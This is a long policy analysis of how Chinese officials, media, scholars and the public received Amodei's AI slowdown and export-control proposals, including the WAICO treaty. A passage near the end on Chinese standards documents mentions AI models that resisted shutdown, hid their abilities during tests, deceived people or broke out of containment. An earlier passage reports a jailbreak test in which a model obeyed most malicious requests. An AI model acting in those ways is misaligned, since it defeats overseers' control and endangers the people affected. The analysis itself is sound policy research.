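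Someone could arrive at this plan in good faith. If American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, each month of lead is a month they could use for safety work. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges this constraint on pacing among democracies. A sincere fear of AI therefore gives him a reason to want China further behind. The lock-in claim fits his position far better than the pretext claim.

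Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen makes matters worse, because it applies equally to China. If being three years behind is that dangerous, no Chinese government could accept it, whatever the Americans promised. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like aggression to the other. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for never discussing it.

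Some American scholars share the Chinese objection to a permanent second place. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) answered the January 2025 essay by arguing that China's progress made international collaboration the rational response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He advises using the threat of restrictions, or "throttling", to bargain for a mutual deal, whereas Amodei asked for as large a lead as possible.

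### How the authors defend it

Anthropic anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote that it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, which would give Washington more influence over safety in China. It also argued that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments afraid to regulate.

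The second argument is stronger. A company whose rival is a week behind has a reason to skip a month of testing. Anthropic also had evidence that Chinese labs were less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support helping or pressing Chinese labs to test their models, but they support holding the labs back only if no milder measure would work.

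The claim about influence is weaker, because the nuclear record suggests that a country far behind will put off signing an agreement until it has caught up. The New Indian Express cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the model, if the leader pauses and the follower races on, cutting the follower's chip supply does not end the situation, but it ends if the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident data with Beijing.

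Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, criticized the May paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He finds the evidence on close races unclear, citing a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams do not know each other's abilities, adding teams raises the danger at low levels of capability but lowers it at higher ones. He also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if chips that can report on their own use become a way of checking an agreement. Ding allows that the controls might still be justified, but thinks Anthropic should have admitted this drawback.

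Ding spends most of his article questioning the urgency. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now put it in 2028. Ding says people in his field have expected it to be two years away ever since he joined in 2017. He also thinks new technologies take decades to change armies and economies, and notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has strong cloud companies. If he is right, a one-year lead in 2028 matters much less than Anthropic believes.

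This weakens both the case for the controls and the lock-in claim. If AI spreads slowly, China has decades to catch up, and the rankings won't be fixed by 2028. Ding also says little about AI that speeds up AI research, which Amodei later gave as his first reason for slowing down.

Amodei also defends the coalition as open to countries that are not natural allies, provided they meet its standards. But he wrote that members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of practising in Xinjiang. China therefore cannot join as long as the party governs as it does now. Even if that condition is fair, Beijing is unlikely to regard the coalition as open.

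The lab leaders accept some limits on themselves, which many of their critics overlook. In June, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for the government to have the power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In September, he invited evaluators into his company without waiting for anyone else. These are real burdens, though a Chinese company that cannot buy chips would not consider them comparable to its own.

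### What Beijing and the state newspapers replied

When asked about the September essay, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called on all parties to work together and did not mention containment. He complained of "fearmongering" but did not say whether he meant Amodei's warnings about AI or his warnings about China.

The Global Times called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", ABC News reports. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also quotes the newspaper as saying the aim was to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper described the essay's chip and distillation demands accurately, but the charge of exclusion is harder to support because the essay proposes four levels of cooperation with China. The "Cold War playbook" label had already been used outside China, when the German technology site The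 Decoder applied it to Amodei's previous essay in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

China Daily's editorial made the lock-in argument in calmer language. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, the editorial said that restrictions on China were spreading to software because limits on chips had failed. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it added. But it ended by urging the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety. It also compared the American companies to a club that sets its rules before its guest list. That complaint is about procedure, and inviting China early might have answered it.

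The hostile replies are poor evidence that Beijing dismisses the danger. China's updated safety framework, published on the day of Guo's reply, said that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* reports that the state security minister Chen Yixin, whose essay appeared on the same day as Amodei's, cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Some Chinese technology media also covered Amodei's essay neutrally.

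Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to have avoided the harshest of this criticism. He supported Amodei's essay, as Altman and Elon Musk did, but when China Daily complained of a "coordinated play", it named the other three and not him. Hassabis has long suggested international bodies for AI modelled on the CERN physics laboratory and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he has put less emphasis on keeping China behind. That might explain why the editorial left him out, but one editorial is weak evidence. There is no clear case of his own proposals drawing an attack like the one on Amodei.

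Amodei's wording probably made the replies harsher. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci points out that Amodei called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" in his essay while hoping that it would negotiate. Falcucci would have preferred Amodei to begin with what both countries stand to lose.

### The charge of commercial self-interest

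Other Chinese critics focused more on Anthropic's profits. *Science and Technology Daily* responded to the May paper with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Its reporters wrote that Anthropic wanted to belittle Chinese models, weaken its competitors and get government help in selling abroad. They noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and they advised the company to lower its prices because its models cost dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

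All three policies in that paper would indeed help Anthropic sell its models. But the reporters also claimed that Anthropic had pressed for tougher measures instead of dialogue, when it had advocated both. They did not answer the company's evidence about safety testing or repression. The timing gave them some reason for suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic published the paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports.

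Two weeks before the September essay, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a more personal criticism. It contrasted the beautiful future in *Machines of Loving Grace* with Anthropic's plans for a record stock market listing and with Chinese official warnings about its programming tool. It asked how "a company convinced that it was saving humanity" had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony. That wording implies that Anthropic believes what it says, which contradicts the pretext claim.

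In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui give the most careful version of the commercial argument about the June essay. They see safety and profit as compatible. In their view, warnings of catastrophe help Anthropic present itself to investors as the responsible company before its listing, and compulsory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers more than Anthropic, which already tests its models thoroughly. They also suggest a political motive, since Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration and its support for export controls and a democratic alliance might repair the relationship.

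Yao and Guo's best evidence is about weapons. Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons at home but allowing them against foreign enemies, giving the defence of Ukraine as an example. Yao and Guo reply that the danger from such weapons does not stop at the border. This evidence supports the selective-use claim and is unrelated to Anthropic's sales.

The point about start-ups and universities is less convincing, because Amodei's tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power that few of them could reach. The claim of a political motive is also hard to check. Yao and Guo note that a day after the essay appeared, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. The essay therefore did not win Amodei favour, but he may still have written it for that purpose.

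Americans also accuse the labs of commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he doubts that such companies should regulate themselves.

In December 2026 Amodei wrote in a second essay on pacing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is true on some occasions but not others. Commercial interest easily explains the China proposals, but it explains less well why a company would ask the government for the power to block its products, unless it expects its rivals to fail the tests more often. Both motives are probably present. A Chinese negotiator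 would need to know which one Anthropic would follow when they conflict, and its conduct in a slowdown in which it lost customers would be better evidence of that than another essay.

### What Washington adopted

Amodei asked for the slowdown and the restrictions together, but he does not control American policy. Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The center, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to discuss pacing with Beijing anyway.

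The administration was not eager for all of Amodei's restrictions either. NDTV reports that it had held back from sanctions over distillation and was open to selling China the H200, partly because Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths. But in November it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, as Amodei had asked. His essay probably did not cause that decision, since officials had long worried about the loophole. Amodei had proposed the restriction as part of a slowdown, which the president still opposed at the end of 2026.

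## How widespread the containment reading is

Chinese state newspapers attacked Amodei's slowdown plan within two days, but a handful of editorials is poor evidence of how many people in China share their view. Researchers have counted Chinese articles about Western AI warnings, collected Chinese experts' statements on AI risk, and polled the Chinese public about the United States. None of these researchers set out to measure the containment reading, so their results are only indirect evidence of how widespread it is.

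### Chinese coverage of four American essays

Calvin Duff made the most useful count while on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four essays predicting superintelligence within a few years. The sources include news sites, accounts on the messaging app WeChat and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

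All four essays contain much that a suspicious reader could cite as evidence of a wish to contain China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues for keeping American dominance through a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a hypothetical race between the United States and China. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat.

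| Essay | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | not given |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | not given |
| "AI 2027" | over 20 | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | over 20 | 18% |
| All four | 61 | 43% |

Yet Duff classed 85 per cent of the 61 sources as neutral, meaning that the writer took no position on the essay. At most nine can have been hostile, and some of those may have been enthusiastic. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised it faithfully and even described him as "gentle and elegant".

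Duff gives percentages rather than counts for the mentions of competition. The overall figure, 43 per cent of 61 sources, works out to 26. The other two percentages correspond to roughly 12 of the 20 sources on "AI 2027" and 4 of the 22 on Amodei's essay, which would leave about 10 of the 19 on the other two essays.

If the 61 sources were a random sample of Chinese writing on Western AI safety, a standard formula called the Wilson interval would give a likely range for the true neutral share. With n = 61, p = 52/61 and z = 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the range is

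(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.83 ± 0.09,

or about 74 to 92 per cent. The same formula gives 31 to 55 per cent for the share that mentions US-China competition.

Duff chose the four essays, and two of them account for about two-thirds of the 61 sources, so the sources are not a random sample. They also probably represent fewer than 61 independent judgements, because Chinese outlets copy one another. Several early articles on "AI 2027", for example, gave its length as 76 pages when it has 71.

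Readership also varies widely. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu discussions of Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. So the share of neutral articles may be quite different from the share of readers who saw neutral coverage. And a writer who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, resent it or just want clicks.

### What Chinese editors left out

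Many of the neutral sources covered an edited version of the argument. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in its translation. AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that left out everything about China.

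Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without orders from the state. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some of the sources discuss the passages on China. Duff adds that readers of technology news may care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

These omissions make the neutral coverage hard to interpret. A Chinese journalist who wanted to complain that Amodei had attacked the party would first have to repeat the attack, which is risky, so some journalists may have resented the essay but kept quiet. An editor who admired the essay could also have cut the offending paragraph to make the translation more likely to stay online. Either way, readers of the edited version missed some of the passages most likely to make them suspicious.

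The gap between 60 and 18 per cent has at least two possible explanations. Amodei criticises the party directly, so fear of the censors could explain why so few writers on his essay mentioned the rivalry. But the race with China is the plot of "AI 2027", while Amodei discusses China as one of several dangers in a long essay. A writer with no fear of the censors might still have left the rivalry out of a short summary.

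### The answer depends on the outlet

English-language state media alone are an unreliable guide to how widespread suspicion of American AI safety proposals is in China, because they are written for foreigners and their editors choose which proposals to attack. In September 2026, coverage in the Global Times and China Daily made that suspicion look nearly universal.

The Chinese-language party press is more varied. Science and Technology Daily has attacked Anthropic's motives, but in March 2025 the People's Daily printed an article by the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong whose title called for stronger international governance of AI and more cooperation. In academic journals, scholars such as Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi complain about who makes the rules but usually accept that AI is dangerous.

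Zhihu discussions may include views that the technology media leave out. In an April 2025 thread with more than 36 answers, many users objected that "AI 2027" cast China as the antagonist. Some suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy rather than make a serious forecast, which is close to the pretext claim. One user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had made good predictions before, but still criticised it. People who answer such questions tend to have strong opinions, so the thread probably exaggerates both the hostility and the interest.

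Duff's sources and the September editorials differ in timing as well as in type of outlet. Duff published in May, before Washington's order on Anthropic's models, the American agencies' advisory on distillation, and Amodei's September essay, which asked for both a slowdown and restrictions on China. By September, some technology outlets, such as Huxiu and 36Kr, were no longer neutral about Anthropic either.

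Duff had concluded that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI in China". The September editorials weaken that conclusion but don't refute it, because the Foreign Ministry's reply was much milder than the newspapers'. Nobody has repeated Duff's count for the September essay, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese opinion changed or whether state newspapers had always been more hostile than the technology press.

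### Collections of Chinese warnings

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by Chinese officials, senior academics and company experts that acknowledge extreme risks from AI. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added others such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They then made a similar search in the United States.

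Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both China and the United States worried about AI that improves itself very rapidly or escapes human control. One Chinese standards document includes a warning to developers about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an "influential minority".

This is good evidence that such views exist in China, but it can't show how common they are. Wasil and Durgin searched for people who accepted the risk, and they warn that their method was neither systematic nor comprehensive. They also list US-China competition as a topic for later research. Four of their five Chinese quotations on international governance come from a single document, the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

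*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an April memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the same limitation. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese willingness to cooperate. The memo's eleven entries include Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning against "reckless competition" and two entries on Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Wasil and Durgin also quote. Adding the two collections would therefore count some people twice.

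The last entry is Xiao Qian, whom MIRI quotes on the need to address "the existential risks of AI". Xiao is also one of the clearest proponents of the lock-in claim, so she would belong in a collection of Chinese complaints about containment too. The number of Chinese experts who warn of catastrophe is therefore almost no guide to how many suspect American motives, though it does help to show that the pretext claim is not the general view among them.

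### What the polls asked

No known published survey asks Chinese experts or the Chinese public why Westerners warn about AI. The closest is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online poll of 2,000 adults by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In that poll, 79 per cent thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, 13 per cent thought it wanted healthy competition, and 15 per cent thought it wanted cooperation. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

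The 79 per cent figure concerns American strategy in general. A person can believe that Washington wants to contain China without believing that warnings about runaway AI are part of the plan. The lock-in claim does not assume a hostile motive, so some of the other 21 per cent might accept it.

CISS also asked respondents how seriously various dangers threatened China. About 44 per cent rated a technological blockade as a high or very high threat, compared with 30 per cent for uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI.

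The same poll included an experiment that shows how easily such opinions change. Three groups read a positive, neutral or negative news report on trade with the United States before answering questions about the country, while a fourth group read nothing. Those who read the negative report gave the United States 35 points out of 100, while those who read the neutral one gave it 50. A poll taken during a week of hostile editorials could therefore find much more suspicion than one taken a month earlier. The experiment also makes the 79 per cent figure harder to interpret, because many respondents had just read one of these reports.

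Other polls ask more general questions. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 adults conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In it, 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, but 68 per cent thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. At least 41 per cent must therefore have held both views.

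The only survey here that focuses on AI risk is Corvino and Li's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), which questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Thirty-five per cent supported a six-month pause in AI development and 43 per cent opposed it. A student might oppose a pause out of optimism, suspicion or ambition, so the result doesn't show how many students distrust American motives. Corvino and Li note that public survey data on AI from China is relatively rare.

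Fear also affects what people tell pollsters. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said the United States was not a friend. They named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends. According to The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry and Russian, North Korean allies?* (2025), Yawei Liu, one of the survey's authors, said the choice "counters common sense in China". The authors thought self-censorship and worry about monitoring had probably affected some answers.

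Because of self-censorship, polls may exaggerate suspicion of America and the technology articles Duff used may understate it, but nobody knows by how much. Poll respondents who fear monitoring have a reason to give the patriotic answer and sound more suspicious than they are, while technology writers have a reason to avoid mentioning the rivalry at all.

### Scholars who soften the reading

Some Chinese scholars think China partly misreads American intentions. The clearest example is Cai (2025), in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"). The trap is the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Cai describes a "mirrored fear", in which the established power exaggerates its rival's hostility and the rising power overestimates the other's intention to suppress it. She also observes that when one country restricts technology to guard against a risk, the other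 sees an attempt to gain an advantage.

Cai calls the relationship between the United States and China "symbiotic rivalry". She argues that the two will go on competing, but that supply chains, shared dangers and an international community of researchers limit their competition. She points out that both signed the Bletchley Declaration even though they had not regained each other's trust, because losing control of AI could be a disaster for both. She also thinks safety work can calm the rivalry, because each country has less reason to panic if the other makes its models more transparent and easier to control.

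Disputes over chips and access to models have weakened some of these ties. Shared danger is the strongest part of Cai's argument because it doesn't depend on trade.

Cai doubts some of the suspicion about motives but accepts much of the containment reading's claim about lock-in. She writes that countries with the power to make rules can use technical barriers to lock in their advantage, and she urges China to seek more influence over AI standards. It is hard to find a scholar in mainland China who goes further and publicly denies that American AI policy aims to hold China back. This may reflect what scholars there believe, but they would also gain little by defending Washington.

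### Belief and position-taking

Public statements from China are hard to interpret because people avoid contradicting the party and may repeat a message on instruction. Still, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, gives good reason to doubt that their warnings are a show for foreigners. Most of the statements it cites were made in Chinese on Chinese platforms, many in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

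According to the essay, it is also plausible that some experts talk about AI safety to look like visionaries, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little of substance to add. Their actions are better evidence of sincerity than their statements. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks, much as Chinese critics allege Anthropic does.

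The same tests apply to accusations of containment. A Global Times editorial in English is partly a message to foreigners, and its writer doesn't have to act on it. Gao Longxu wrote a briefing in Chinese on the network of safety institutes and tried to predict how the network would affect Chinese developers. A false prediction would have been little use to readers, so the briefing is better evidence that some specialists sincerely expect exclusion.

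Official technical documents are evidence against Beijing privately believing that AI safety is a pretext for containing China. MIRI notes that in September 2026, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. The standards body also covered industry reports of models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment. Officials who thought American companies had made up these dangers would have little reason to warn Chinese developers about them.

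### A coding scheme that would settle more

A modest research team could measure the containment reading directly by sorting Chinese texts according to the claim each one makes.

| Code | Use it when the writer claims that | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Westerners invent or inflate AI risk in order to restrain China | The Global Times editorial on Amodei's slowdown plan |
| Selective use | The risk is real, but Washington invokes it against China and exempts itself | Science and Technology Daily on America as AI's "supervillain" |
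| Lock-in | A safety remedy would preserve the present ranking, whatever its purpose | Xiao's April 2026 article |
| None of these | Washington is abusing chip controls or a company is chasing profits, with no link between AI safety and holding China back | The Commerce Ministry's complaints of over-securitisation |

The last code matters because Chinese officials complain about chip controls all the time, and counting every such complaint would make the containment reading look much more common than it is. A text could receive several of the other codes. The team would also record whether the writer accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether the claim is the writer's own or a quotation, and whether the text leaves out what the original said about China.

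To avoid choosing only provocative essays, the team could pick a dozen events in advance, half of them proposals that restrict China and half warnings about AI that involve no demands on China. It would then collect everything that the five kinds of outlet published in the two weeks after each event, though academic journals publish slowly and might need a full year. Drawing 200 texts at random from each kind would give a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points per kind. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every one of the 1,000 texts, they would need about 670 hours in total, or two months each of full-time work.

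The two readers should work separately, and the team should correct their rate of agreement for chance, usually with Cohen's kappa, κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If each reader finds the pretext claim in 10 per cent of the texts and they agree on 90 per cent of all the texts, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8, so the team would need to sharpen its definitions before trusting the count.

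Counting texts won't reveal what people are afraid to write. The team could save each text on the day it appears and check later whether anyone has deleted or altered it. To measure public opinion, it could use a list experiment. One group of respondents sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same four plus "Americans exaggerate the dangers of AI to hold China back". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the public accepts the added statement, and no respondent has had to reveal an opinion on it. The team could ask a third group directly whether they agree with that statement, to see how much fear changes the answer.

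The most informative part would be comparing Chinese responses to American warnings about AI with responses to warnings that come with proposals to restrict China. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with two Chinese academics. Duff found that a widely republished Chinese commentary emphasised his fears and his proposal for a treaty. If Chinese writers call even warnings like his a pretext for containing China, they distrust the warnings themselves. If they do so only when Americans also propose to restrict China, they probably object to the restrictions.

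## Tying safety cooperation to capacity building and technology access

Chinese diplomats seldom reject Western proposals on AI safety outright. They usually answer that rules on AI are legitimate only if they also protect every country's right to develop the technology and help poorer countries obtain it. Beijing calls this help "capacity building", which covers computing power, data, skills and models.

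The argument has older roots in the right to development. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on that right in 1986, with only the United States voting against it, and China has long treated development as a primary human right. But the declaration made the human person the central subject of development, while the rights in Chinese documents on AI are mostly those of countries. A government can invoke its country's right to development against an export ban even if its citizens have little say in how it uses AI.

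### The wording

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In it, China declared that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and called for keeping AI under human control. China presented both the supply of technology and human control as parts of governance, without making human control conditional on supply. A country that withholds technology can therefore be accused of undermining governance.

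Washington had tightened its chip export rules the day before China announced the Initiative. The Initiative can't have been a reply to those changes, because a document of this kind takes longer than a day to prepare, but it could have been a reply to the 2022 rules, which were already a year old.

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building without a vote. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That March, China had sponsored an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which also asked for help for developing countries. Both governments could therefore endorse both AI safety and capacity building, at least in non-binding texts. American diplomats could accept the phrase about business because it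 did not mention chips, and because they could also have used it to complain that China shuts out American chatbots.

That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a capacity-building plan in New York. China promised to hold ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025 and offered cooperation on infrastructure, data and risk assessment. Two days earlier, the US State Department and a group of American companies had announced a similar partnership worth more than $100 million.

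China's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* of July 2025 (Xinhua, 2025) described AI as a possible "international public good". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published model weights nearly fit this definition, but chips don't. China also wanted leading countries to help others build laboratories and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. Mutual recognition would ease the Chinese fear that Western governments might accept only their own laboratories' certificates.

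Governments friendly to Beijing have adopted much of this language but have been less willing to commit resources. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, welcomed the capacity-building resolution, according to GMT8 Press' *Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2025). They also called for a balance between development and security in AI regulation. But Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows that they promised resources for one another's AI projects only "on a voluntary basis".

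### Geneva, Shanghai and BRICS

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, covers both safe AI and gaps in capacity, but TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes an argument mostly about growth. The Americans said that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. The Chinese presented their cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks neither UN body can produce binding rules.

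A week later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned against overstretching the concept of national security, which The Business Times' *Waico* interpreted as a rebuke to American policy. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that he criticised restrictions on chip exports too. The speech thus combined an offer of help to poorer countries with a complaint about controls that mainly hurt China.

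A proposal for open-source AI cooperation followed in September within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India but not the United States. This repeated the offer in a smaller forum. BRICS leaders had issued a statement on AI governance in 2025, and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of that statement.

### What WAICO can do

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). TNW lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*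 (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Yicai reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. Pakistan's foreign minister later put the number at about 50, according to the Syrian news agency SANA, but he may have included countries that had only expressed interest.

No G7 or EU country joined WAICO in July, but it isn't simply an anti-Western bloc. Magliveras names Kenya as a signatory, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched.

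According to Magliveras, who reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article, members are to promote AI that is available to all, narrow the gap in access, address risks together, and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development. The quoted phrase closely resembles the one in the 2024 UN resolution, but it now appears in a treaty. WAICO, which covers only civilian AI, will match suppliers with buyers, organise training, encourage open-source work, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards.

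Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to inspect a model, order a safety test or punish a member. He thinks it might still adopt binding principles, which the UN could later use in its own work. These principles would bind only members, and China is the only member that is a leading developer of frontier models. WAICO could therefore shape the products that Kenya or Indonesia buys much more easily than it could stop an American company from training a dangerous model.

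WAICO's Council, which includes all members, makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision if nobody abstained. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto. But the headquarters will be in Shanghai, and the Council may accept money from governments, companies and individuals as long as it does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore fund a training project whose participants may later become its customers.

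The agreement needed only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it first, and the Russian government accepted it by 18 November, according to Vesti.ru. It took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, though this may be only the date of the Russian decree. Pakistan expected the governing body to meet in mid-December. Magliveras worries that if other countries are slow to ratify, two or three governments could end up running an organisation meant to be global.

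Caixin Global (2026) points out that WAICO stands outside the UN system, although Beijing has long insisted that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. Chinese diplomats can say that WAICO supports the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But a separate body also gives Beijing another forum when the UN is deadlocked.

### How the link works in a negotiation

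Suppose Washington proposes that nobody may train a model above a certain size until outside experts have tested it. A Chinese negotiator who called the danger imaginary would contradict Beijing's own warnings. The negotiator could much more easily ask whether countries without such models would get a say in the tests or computing power of their own. The delegates would then have to discuss fairness as well as danger, and the Americans would have to explain what they would offer in return for the limits they want others to accept.

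Raising these questions also attracts votes in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that usually negotiates alongside China, has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority. Few of these countries expect to train a frontier model soon, so a limit on training would hardly constrain them, but they would also gain little from it unless it came with technology or money. Washington's reluctance to engage makes it easier for China to win their support. In February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

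If AI governance includes an equal right to develop AI, a country that withholds chips is breaking the rules it asks others to follow. Beijing can then demand that Washington loosen its export controls as part of any safety agreement, and say it is doing so on behalf of all countries.

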